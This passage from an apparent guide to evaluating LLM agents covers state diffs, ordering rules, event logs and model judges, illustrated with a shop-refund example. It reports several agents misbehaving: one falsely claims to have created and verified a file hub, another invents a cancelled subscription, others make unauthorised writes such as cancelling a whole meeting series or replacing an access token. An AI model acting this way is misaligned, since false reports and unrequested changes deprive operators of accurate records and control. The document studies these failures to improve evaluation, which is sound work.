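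Shi and colleagues tested this on recorded runs by four models, on 509 ToolSandbox scenarios and 39 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They compared it with grading each run as a whole. Their main measure is how well a scoring method separates the models:

separation = (standard deviation ÷ mean of the models' scores) × √(share of model pairs more than one point apart)

| Tasks | Separation, whole run | Separation, stages | Steps saved by stopping early |
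|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 0.0270 | 0.0500 | 17.74% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0324 | 0.0857 | 8.40% |

A scoring method can spread models further apart and still rank them wrongly. On SWE-bench Pro, stage-wise grading reversed the order of two of the six pairs of models, moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro from last place to second, and the separation measure doesn't show which placing is right. The sample was also small, because Shi and colleagues lost 61 of their initial 100 tasks to technical failures. Some models' average scores varied by several points between repeats.

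Early stopping accounts for much of the gain. In a smaller test on 100 ToolSandbox scenarios, separation was 0.0228 for whole runs, 0.0528 for the full system, and 0.0286 for the system with stopping turned off. The savings were estimated by cutting recorded runs short. The main results don't include how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded, which an operator would want to know before stopping live runs.

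For agents that can change records, the comparison with the forbidden events listed by ToolSandbox's experts may be the most important result. When the generated plans marked an action as forbidden, the experts agreed 91.8% of the time. But the plans contained only 75.3% of the actions on the experts' lists. Missing a quarter of the forbidden actions is tolerable in a tool for comparing models, but much less so when the tool is the only check on refunds. A shop could let a model draft the milestones, but a person should write the list of forbidden actions.

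### Checking an ordering rule by program

The shop's identity requirement can be written as a rule without describing the rest of the run: every refund to customer c must come after a successful identity check of c.

A program can check this from the log. *AgentLTL* (2026) represents a run as a list of calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. In those terms the rule is:

for every call i that issues a refund, there is an earlier call j < i that checks identity, succeeds, and concerns the same customer as i

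The program needs only one pass through the log:

1. Start with an empty list of verified customers.
2. Whenever `verify_identity` succeeds, add that customer to the list.
3. At each `issue_refund`, find out who owns the order. If that customer isn't on the list, the run fails.

Agents A and C pass, and agents B and D fail. Exact match had rejected all four, and F1 had given D a perfect score. Agent E also passes, even though it paid the refund twice, because it verified the customer first. Catching the double payment requires another rule that limits the total refunds on an order to what the policy allows.

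The details of the wording matter. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a formula for a similar rule, that a refund may happen only after a policy check:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

U means "until" and G means "always", so the formula means that there is either no refund until a check or no refund at all. In a demonstration with four similar rules, a program caught a violation of each. A guard that checked each call separately missed all four, because each call was allowed by itself and broke a rule only because of the calls before it. The demonstration used one constructed violation per rule, so it shows what such a program can detect but doesn't measure how often agents break the rules.

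If "check" in that formula meant any identity check, a failed check or a check of a different customer would satisfy it, and one check would cover every later refund. The shop's rule avoids these problems by referring to the customer and the result. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language for writing such rules, in which a condition on an earlier call can refer to that call's output. The output must already have been returned. Otherwise, when a harness lets an agent send several calls at once, the agent could request the check and the refund together and pay before learning that the check had failed.

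Rules like this accept new routes because they forbid only particular things, whereas a reference path treats anything not on it as a deviation. If the shop adds a tool that finds orders by email address, agents that use it will fail an exact match until somebody rewrites the reference, but the identity rule needs no change. The identity rule would need changing if it named one verification tool and the shop introduced another way to verify callers, such as a code sent by text, so it is better for the rule to require only that the caller is verified.

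Rules can also cover what an agent must check before it makes a claim. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores runs against a list of what the agent must check and which information it may use, without prescribing a path. An agent that tells the kettle customer "you haven't had a refund yet" without looking at the order would fail even if the statement were true. In one case study, two language models gave an agent's plausible answer 0.85 or more, while GroundEval's program gave it zero because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. The program drafts its list from an observed run, so a person has to correct the draft before anyone relies on it.

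An agent that does nothing breaks no ordering rules, so these rules need to be paired with a check of the outcome. They also can't establish that the agent used what it retrieved. A log may show that the agent opened the refund policy before paying, but not that the policy affected the amount.

A rule covers only what its author wrote. Suppose the airline in the Opus 4.5 case forbids flight changes on any booking that is in basic economy at the time of the change. The agent can upgrade the booking and then change the flight without breaking the rule, because the booking is no longer in basic economy. The airline could prevent this by forbidding flight changes on any booking that was in basic economy when the conversation began. The agent could still cancel and rebook, because it would never change a flight on the old booking.

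## Checking what changed in the records

A state diff lists every record that a run added, removed or altered, so it would include Agent E's second refund, which the identity rule missed. An evaluator compares that list with the changes the task permits.

### How to make a state diff

A program usually does the work, in eight steps:

1. Load a fresh copy of the database from a fixed template, so that every run starts from the same s_0.
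2. Copy every table.
3. Run the agent.
4. Copy every table again, which gives s_T.
5. Drop the columns that always vary between runs, such as the time of a row's last update.
6. Match the rows in the two copies by primary key, the value that identifies each row (an order number, for example).
7. List the differences.
8. Compare the list with the changes that the task permits.

Step 7 produces three groups:

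added = rows whose key appears only in s_T

removed = rows whose key appears only in s_0

altered = rows whose key appears in both, with different contents

The program matches rows by key so it can detect altered rows. If it compared only whole rows, a corrected address would look like one customer removed and another added.

With a fresh copy, the list contains only the agent's changes. In a working shop, staff and other software update orders all day, so a diff of the live database would mix their changes with the agent's.

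Dropping columns from the diff can hide important changes. If the evaluator ignores all dates, for example, an agent could change the delivery date on an order so that a kettle delivered 45 days ago falls within the 30-day refund limit, and the diff would not show it.

In step 8, a lenient evaluator checks only that the expected changes happened. A strict one applies the closed-world rule, which counts any change that isn't on the permitted list as a side effect.

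### A kettle refund with two mistakes

Suppose the shop gives its agent a sixth tool, `update_customer`, for correcting contact details. The agent verifies the customer and issues the $40 refund. The payment system is slow to respond, so the agent issues the refund again. The customer also mentions that she is staying with her sister this month, and the agent replaces her home address with her sister's. The task permits only one change, a new $40 refund on order 1042.

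| Change | Table and key | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Refunds, R-501 | – | Order 1042, $40 | Permitted |
| Added | Refunds, R-502 | – | Order 1042, $40 | Side effect: the task permits only one |
| Altered | Customers, C-318, address | 14 Mill Lane | 9 Harbour Street | Side effect |
| Altered | Customers, C-318, last updated | 2 March | 9 March | Ignored column |

This run would pass if the test checked only for a $40 refund on order 1042. Counting the refunds would reveal the duplicate. Only the closed-world rule would catch the change to the customer's address, since nobody writing a refund test would think to check it.

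### Agent-Diff's assertions and scores

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 224 tasks, set in copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project tracking, and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that sends requests to what appears to be the real service, and the harness redirects them to the copy. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one, and tag the other if it mentions Argentina.

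Each task has a list of assertions that describe the expected changes. For the kettle refund, a single assertion would be enough:

- Type of change: added
- Table: refunds
- Conditions: the order is 1042 and the amount is $40
- Expected count: 1

The conditions leave out the refund number, which the database generates. They also don't specify the agent's steps, so it can reach the result by any route.

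A run is clean if an assertion accounts for every change, apart from changes to ignored fields. Pysklo and colleagues then calculate two results for each task:

score = clean × number of assertions satisfied

pass = 1 if the run is clean and satisfies every assertion, and 0 otherwise

Here "clean" is 1 or 0, so one unexpected change removes all partial credit. Suppose an agent satisfies three of a task's four assertions. It scores 3 out of 4 if it changed nothing else, but 0 if it also unexpectedly changed an address. AgentBoard's progress score would still be 0.75. A model's overall score is its total across all tasks divided by the total number of assertions, so tasks with more assertions count for more.

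A stray label gets the same zero as a deleted calendar. AgentRelBench, described in a later section, instead assigns a value to the damage found in a diff.

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, with three runs per task. These results come from runs in which the agent had no documentation for the service:

| Model | Overall score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 76% |
| Devstral-2512 | 86.0 | 74% |
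| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2 | 75.4 | 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.5 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but comparing the columns is still useful. Grok 4.1 Fast scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash, even though its pass rate is 15 percentage points lower, because it earned more partial credit on tasks it didn't finish. For an agent that handles refunds, the pass rate is the better guide, since a person still has to sort out a half-finished case.

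The scores don't separate failing to complete the task from changing something else. But runs with side effects earn nothing, so each score limits how common they can be. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1, so these runs can account for at most 11.9% of the assertions. For Llama 4 Scout the limit is 62%, which is too high to be very informative.

One run shows how a diff can catch a false report. The task was to create a hub, which is a shared collection of files in Box, and add eight files to it. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its requests to the wrong part of the service and got empty replies. It then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result. None of the eight assertions checked against the diff held, so it scored zero. With the documentation, the same model satisfied all eight.

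### Thinkingbox and repeated success

An evaluator can write out the complete database that a correct run should leave behind, instead of listing permitted changes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, did this for Thinkingbox, a benchmark built largely at Microsoft. It has 507 business cases from online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A program compares the final database with the expected one, field by field, and fails the run if a change is missing, wrong or extra. Duplicate records and changes to unrelated customers count as extra.

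In 30 of the cases, a model judge also checks the agent's closing message, for example to confirm that the agent didn't disclose a hotel's confidential classification. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the other 477, an agent could make the right change, misreport it and still pass.

Each model ran 20 times on every case. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5% of runs, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 47.5% of the cases. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but in all 20 on only 17.6% of the cases, and for Qwen3.8-27B the figures were 51.7% and 10.9%. The success rate across runs therefore overstated reliability much more for the weaker models.

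The models also failed in different patterns. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every case, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row (about 0.03% of the time). So it must handle nearly half the cases dependably, and it averages about 36% on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the cases, but its results were mixed on 78% of all cases, where it averaged about 52%. A business could plausibly give Opus 5 the kinds of case it always gets right and keep the others for staff. Qwen has few such cases, and one successful demonstration would not show which they are.

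Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their most prominent fault. On average, 10.3% were wrong updates, in which the agent's change went through but left the records in the wrong state. The share was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 27.8% for o3-pro, an older OpenAI model. These figures don't measure how often agents damaged records, because each failed run has only one label. Most failures, 79.9%, were labeled as tool errors that the agent didn't recover from, and some of those runs may also have left incorrect records.

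### Validators that look only for the requested change

Many tests are more lenient. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that type commands in a terminal with agents that use a web browser or a fixed set of tools. Its 729 tasks run on the business platforms ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. For tasks that change records, validators check for the requested result before the run, so that a task can't pass if the agent does nothing, and again afterward. These checks would miss an unrelated change.

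Bechard and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate how much the validators missed. They examined every request to change something in 2,911 runs by terminal agents and 2,914 by agents with fixed tools. The terminal agents attempted 3.30 changes per task, against 1.23 for the agents with fixed tools, though the platforms refused 31% of the terminal agents' attempts.

| Extra writes | Terminal agents | Agents with fixed tools |
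|---|---|---|
| Two records created where the task asked for one | 2 of 200 runs | 0 of 200 runs |
| A write during a task that asked only for information | 9 of 465 runs | 2 of 466 runs |

In one of the two duplicate cases, the agent created two problem reports instead of the one requested, and the run still counted as a success. The clearest unrequested write came in a GitLab task to read out the access token for a news feed. With three of the four models, the agent tried to replace the token with a new one.

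These rates, 2% or less, are reassuring for simple tasks, but they probably understate the problem because the audit counted only these two kinds of extra write. An agent that correctly updated one record but also changed another would not be counted in either row. The audit also examined the agents' requests and the platforms' replies, not the records themselves, so it could miss further changes that a request triggered. Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more in harder tasks, and say that measuring them properly requires validators that check that nothing else changed.

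### What a comparison of start and end misses

A strict diff also misses some harmful changes, most obviously those the agent later reverses. If the agent replaces the kettle customer's address by mistake and restores it ten minutes later, the diff will be empty, but a parcel may have gone to the wrong house in the meantime.

A diff of the records can't show that an agent read private data or passed it on, because neither action changes the records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes a retail test in which two customers matched and the lookup returned the wrong one first. Agents changed that customer's account and disclosed their data to the caller. A diff would show only the account change.

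The diff also doesn't show effects outside the database. If the agent emails the kettle customer's details to a courier and the shop's database doesn't store outgoing mail, the email won't appear in the diff. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copied services because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can do a task, but people outside the company do see the notifications.

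A diff also does not show the order of an agent's steps. Agent D, which verified the caller only after paying, leaves exactly the same records as an agent that verified first.

### Adding snapshots and an event log

An evaluation could close most of these gaps by copying the database after every write, as well as at the start and end, and by keeping an event log that lists each action with its time, arguments and result.

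| Problem | Diff of start and end | Snapshot after every write | Log of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a harmful change, then reversed it | Misses it | Shows it | Shows it |
| The agent read another customer's file | Misses it | Misses it | Shows it, if the log includes reads |
| The agent emailed an outside address | Misses it | Misses it | Shows it, if the email tool is logged |
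| The agent paid before checking identity | Misses it | Misses it | Shows it |
| A permitted write set off another change in the database | Shows it | Shows it | May miss it |

The log reveals more of the problems than the snapshots do, and it takes less work to set up, since most harnesses already keep one. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much snapshots add to a good log.

The last row is the reason to keep the diff. A log records what the agent requested, but one request can have several effects. For example, cancelling an order might also cancel the customer's warranty. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by comparing a write's effects with what was approved, before the write becomes final. This method belongs with the later discussion of approval.

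*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a benchmark that works from the log. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. From each run, a program extracts every write that succeeded, noting the tool, the action, the record, the fields changed and whether the effect reached anyone outside the organisation. It replays those writes in order on a copy of s_0 to see whether the agent achieved the goal. Separately, it compares them with the writes that the user authorised:

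unauthorised writes = writes the agent made − writes the user authorised

In one example, a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series. In another, the agent replies to a customer's email as asked, then adds an unrequested comment to an internal ticket. The program counts sending an email as a write, so it can flag a message that a database comparison would not show.

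Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised write, and about half of those had an effect outside the organisation. Among runs that achieved the goal, the share was 12.8%. That figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first. Those tasks had no goal that a run could fail, so every run counted as achieving it, and any write counted as unauthorised. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal included an unauthorised write. This is the fairer figure to compare with Bechard and colleagues' 2% or less, and it is higher partly because SABench's designers built a trap into every task.

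Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made such writes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Yet DeepSeek V3.2 came first on Agent-Diff, where a run with side effects scores zero. The two benchmarks test different things, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

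SABench's formula can miss a duplicate refund because it treats the agent's writes as a set, in which identical items count once. If the log records both of agent E's $40 refunds identically, as refunds on order 1042, the formula counts only one and the run looks authorised. A shop using this formula would need to count the writes as well as match them, or keep a diff of the refunds table alongside the log.

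### Specifying every permitted change

A strict diff and a check of authorised writes both require someone to list what the agent may change. For each task, that person has to decide which records and fields the agent may edit, whether it may notify anyone, and whether the request covers linked records elsewhere. If a correct refund also deducts loyalty points and the list omits the deduction, every correct run fails.

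Some tasks have more than one acceptable outcome. The shop might accept either a $40 refund or a replacement kettle, but an evaluator with one expected database would mark one of them as a failure. Li and colleagues left out such tasks, so Thinkingbox doesn't measure how agents handle them.

An evaluator can loosen the list, for instance by permitting any number of notes on order 1042. SABench similarly permits a few routine bookkeeping writes that the user never mentioned. Each exemption keeps some correct runs from failing, but it also lets the agent do damage unnoticed. For example, an agent could put one customer's card details in a note on another customer's order.

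Reading failed runs is a good way to find legitimate changes that the list omits. Li and colleagues inspected full runs while building Thinkingbox, and revised a case only when a run exposed a fault in the task or its checks, since a model's failure alone doesn't prove that the test is wrong. But a run that makes a harmful change the list permits will pass, so the evaluator has to read some of the successful runs too.

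## Grading steps with a model or a person

Reading whole runs is slow. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label every step of agents' attempts at 305 long desktop-computer tasks, and each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's trajectory, can grade the whole set for about $250. At that price an organisation can afford to grade every run, so the main question is how far it can trust the grades.

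Grading steps, called process supervision, comes from work on mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected human labels for about 800,000 steps of model-written solutions. They found that a grader trained on such labels was more reliable than one trained only on final answers.

### What a judge receives and returns

Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, publish the full instructions they give a judge. The judge receives the task, the definitions of the agent's tools, and every message in the run, including tool results and the opening instructions that contain the company's policy. It also receives a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for the grades:

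- +1 if the step is correct and moves the task forward
- 0 if the step is reasonable but adds little, such as a call that fails because a service is down
- −1 if the step is wrong or harmful, which includes any breach of policy

The judge writes out its reasoning about each step, then returns one label per step and a verdict on the whole run. The judge must rate each step by what the agent knew when it took that step. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake, so the first −1 marks the step at fault.

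Suppose the agent in the kettle case offers the full $46, although the policy excludes delivery.

| Step | Action | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `verify_identity`, which succeeds | +1 | The policy requires it |
| 1 | `look_up_order`, which times out | 0 | A reasonable call that failed for an outside reason |
| 2 | `look_up_order` again, which succeeds | +1 | The agent needs the prices |
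| 3 | `read_policy` | +1 | The agent needs the refund rules |
| 4 | `send_message` offering $46 | −1 | The offer contradicts the policy |
| 5 | `issue_refund` of $46 | −1 | The payment depends on the mistaken offer |
| 6 | `send_message` confirming $46 | −1 | The agent still hasn't corrected the mistake |

This run has three −1 labels but only one original mistake. If the agent had noticed the mistake before paying and lowered its offer to $40, that step would have earned +1 and ended the penalty.

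### How well judges match people

AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 agent runs with 8,509 labelled steps. Five models each attempted 200 tasks, drawn equally from HotpotQA and GAIA (two sets of research questions), the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and τ²-Bench. Two people labelled each run independently. They gave the same label to 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. In the τ²-Bench runs that succeeded, 8.0% of the steps were incorrect, which is more evidence that an agent can make mistakes and still pass a task.

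The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have swayed them. To test this, Fan and colleagues had other people relabel 100 runs without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, so the suggestions probably had at most a modest effect.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. The table shows the best judge and five others. "First error found" is the share of runs in which the judge picked the same first mistake as the annotators, or agreed that there was none.

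| Judge | Steps correct, all tasks | First error found, all tasks | Steps correct, τ²-Bench | First error found, τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% | 83.4% | 63.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% | 80.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
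| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% | 56.9% | 46.8% |

About 66% of the τ²-Bench steps are correct, so a judge that labelled every step correct would get about that score. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower. Even the best judge misidentified the first error in about a third of runs, which is a problem for an engineer who wants to know what to fix.

The judges tended to give +1 too readily, especially to steps that people had labelled neutral. They missed badly formed tool calls, repeated attempts at something that had already failed, and small factual errors and policy breaches in long messages. Sometimes they were too strict and marked a sound step as wrong because of a rule that didn't exist.

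The judges found the first error less often in long runs, with their success rate falling by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter. An earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench (2025), shows a similar problem. It has expert verdicts on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, covering success, side effects, wasted actions and loops. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of the benchmark's data in which three judges recognised 84–88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18–48% among the longest third. Task difficulty may explain part of that drop, since long runs also tend to involve harder tasks.

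Newer judges are close to human level on some questions. Each OSWorld-Pro task consists of subgoals that the agent must complete in order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, with a second person who labelled the same runs. The scores are out of 100 and weight rare and common labels equally.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6-Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
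| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal possible at all? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was again too optimistic, answering that the subgoal was impossible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people. For a refund agent, the comparable mistake would be failing to notice that no refund was allowed.

Judging a whole run seems to be easier. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs by smartphone agents, and the best judge was right about success or failure in 90.9% of them. The average person probably matched the final label more often, about 94% of the time. Pairs of people agreed on only 88.4% of runs, but when two people disagree, one of them is usually right.

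High agreement can also hide how often people miss defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people read the same 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. The readers agreed on 90% of them, largely because most conversations were fine. One reader found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect.

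Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here chance would produce 74% agreement, so kappa is about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelling types of error agreed 86.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. The model judge agreed with them 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. The judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other, but neither kappa is high enough to suggest a dependable standard.

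### Giving the judge an evidence bank or a detailed rubric

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, try to make long runs easier to judge. Their method, TRACE, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps an "evidence bank" with an entry for each step that lists the tool, its input and its result. The judge uses this bank to measure three things:

- Efficiency is the number of entries needed to reach the answer, divided by the number collected.
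- Hallucination is the share of steps at which the agent's written thoughts don't follow from the evidence collected so far.
- Adaptivity is whether the agent acknowledges a failed tool and tries a sensible alternative.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues took correct runs from two benchmarks and had GPT-4o write variants, some with flaws such as redundant calls and misread results. The resulting sets had 761 and 735 trajectories. On the first set, the evidence bank raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at spotting wasted steps from 86.1% to 94.6%, and raised the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's from 55.7% to 70.5%. On the second set, Llama's accuracy rose 19 points, while Claude's fell by less than a point. The method therefore seems most useful for smaller judge models.

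These accuracies are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues kept only the variants that three language models all considered valid, which would have removed many of the debatable cases. The efficiency measure also suits research questions better than refunds. An identity check doesn't help work out that the customer is owed $40, so a judge could count it as waste and prefer an agent that skipped it.

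In ClawTrack, Wu and colleagues give the judge a detailed rubric for each task. There are 12,541 rubric items for 320 tasks, or about 39 per task, and they describe what each of five score levels looks like for each quality. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest from those examples, and people reviewed them. The judge then scores every turn:

turn score = goal × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

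A turn scores zero if the agent pursues the wrong goal, however efficiently. The run's process score is the average over its turns, so a run can score well despite one serious mistake. If five turns score 1 and the turn that pays the refund scores 0, the average is 0.83, well above the pass mark of 0.60. The run would fail only if its separate outcome score reflected the mistake.

The judge's scores matched human scores closely, with a correlation of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.85. When Wu and colleagues had four models grade the same runs, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.81. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little when the rubric is specific, though all four models could still miss the same errors.

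A rubric can also hide problems that a judge finds if it has no category for them. The food-ordering agent that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied had a built-in judge with only three scoring categories: understanding the customer, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising replies. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described mishandled order confirmations or errors in the customer's cart. The rubric had no category for either, so the judge filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The release check didn't use the scores, and every conversation passed. A shop should therefore give each important rule its own category and make sure that a bad score has some effect.

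### Testing a judge with planted faults

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk much like the shop in the kettle example. He started with correct runs and planted one fault in each copy, such as a refund paid without checking that the customer was eligible. Each faulty run then has a clean twin, which gives a simple measure of whether a judge detects anything:

detection = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

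One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

That judge was much worse at checking what the agent told the customer. Mohammadi added an invented sentence to the reply in 50 runs. The judge flagged nine of them, and eight of those nine used the same wording. In one run it missed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge checked the steps, found them in order and passed the run with 92% confidence. A shop would probably need a separate check that compares the final message with the tool results.

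Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When a language model ran the refund desk, a rule-checking program found faults in 13 of 60 runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only six of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. Mohammadi used small models that run on a single workstation, so stronger judges may do better on both kinds of fault.

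### What judge error does to a reported rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of runs with a violation that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag. Suppose that 2% of the shop's runs contain a violation and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
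|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Clean | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 11.4% of runs, nearly six times the true violation rate, and only about 14% of its flags are correct (160 of 1,140). Clean runs far outnumber violations, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces most of the flags. Catching every violation would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, while cutting the error rate on clean runs to 1% would raise it to 62%.

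If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can work back to the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 ÷ 0.70 = 2%. It doesn't identify which of the 1,140 flagged runs are real violations, so somebody still has to read them.

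The estimated violation rate is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the real specificity is 88%, the judge flags 13.4% of runs, and a team that assumes 90% will calculate a violation rate of 4.8%. If the real specificity is 92%, the team will calculate −0.8%. A small test can't measure specificity precisely enough to prevent such errors. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its flags could be correct.

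The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations, the food-ordering agent's release check flagged none, while people found 23 defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that the corrected rate is then zero or negative, whatever the true rate is.

A judge's error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another, because its accuracy depends on the length and type of run. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's success rate with the same sensitivity and specificity. The corrected rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repeats.

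They recommend having people label a random sample of runs. A model first predicts the human label for every run, using the judge's verdict and features such as the run's length. The labels from the sample then correct the average prediction:

estimated rate = average over all runs of [prediction + (audited ÷ chance of audit) × (human label − prediction)]

"Audited" is 1 if a person read the run and 0 otherwise. If people read one run in ten, each correction counts ten times, to represent its own run and nine that nobody read. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average. In the four-agent comparison, this method kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 percentage points.

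The sample has to be random and include runs that the judge passed, which Cao and colleagues' manual reading left out.

### Replacing the judge with a program

Flynt argues that many of these problems disappear if a program does the grading. For example, a judge needs the access rules and the time of each event to tell reliably whether an agent used a document that the user wasn't allowed to see. Once someone has made this information machine-readable, a program can check it directly.

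A program also gives the same result every time, so a change in score after an update must come from the agent. A model judge can give different results for the same runs. When Mohammadi reran his reply-only judge with the same prompt on the same 400 runs, but with a newer version of the software that runs the model, 111 verdicts changed.

Flynt's program, GroundEval, can check whether an agent:

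- opened documents that were off limits to the user, or that didn't yet exist at the time in question
- searched all the required places before reporting that something didn't exist
- retrieved the records behind a claim that one event caused another

It doesn't assess tone, persuasiveness or other matters of opinion. It also can't detect information that reached the agent without a recorded tool call, such as a document an engineer pasted into the agent's instructions.

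In GroundEval's best-known example, two model judges approved an answer that the program scored at zero. The judges saw only the question and the agent's written answer, while the program had the log. The example therefore shows that the log is valuable, but not that a program reads it better than a judge would.

Mohammadi's refund desk is a fairer comparison because his rule-checking program and his step-checking judge both received the full run. The program caught every fault of four kinds but missed every fault of two others. One was invented promises, most of which the judge also missed. The other was looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, and the judge caught all 50 of those faults. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring the full sequence of tools, which also caught all 50. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a live agent that had broken none of the original rules,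 which is the usual problem with requiring a fixed path.

For the kettle refund, a program can check the order of the steps and the amount paid. A model or a person must judge whether "I suppose so" counts as accepting $40, whether "you should get the rest back later" is a promise, and whether a hairline crack makes the kettle damaged goods.

### Why visible reasoning is weaker evidence than actions

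Many trajectories include the agent's visible reasoning, the text it writes before choosing an action. A judge can easily mistake this for a record of why the agent acted, but it is more text from the same model and may not reflect what drove the choice. A logged refund happened whatever the reason for it. Flynt cites research on this problem and scores only the agent's actions and answers.

In the kettle case, an agent could write "the policy excludes delivery" after only guessing the rule, so an evaluator would need to check the log to see whether it had opened the policy.

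TRACE's hallucination measure has this weakness, because it grades the written thoughts. An agent can also score well on it by doing very little. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B had an almost perfect score for avoiding hallucination, but its overall accuracy was 1.5%. It tended to stop when it decided it couldn't continue, so there were few thoughts to grade.

An agent's visible reasoning can still help an evaluator find faulty steps. If the agent writes that it will skip the identity check, the evaluator should look for the missing call, but the evaluator has to check the log even when the agent mentions no such plan. A judge's explanation of its own verdict deserves similar caution. Mohammadi's smallest judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, including clean ones, and gave only 15 different explanations for all 400 verdicts.

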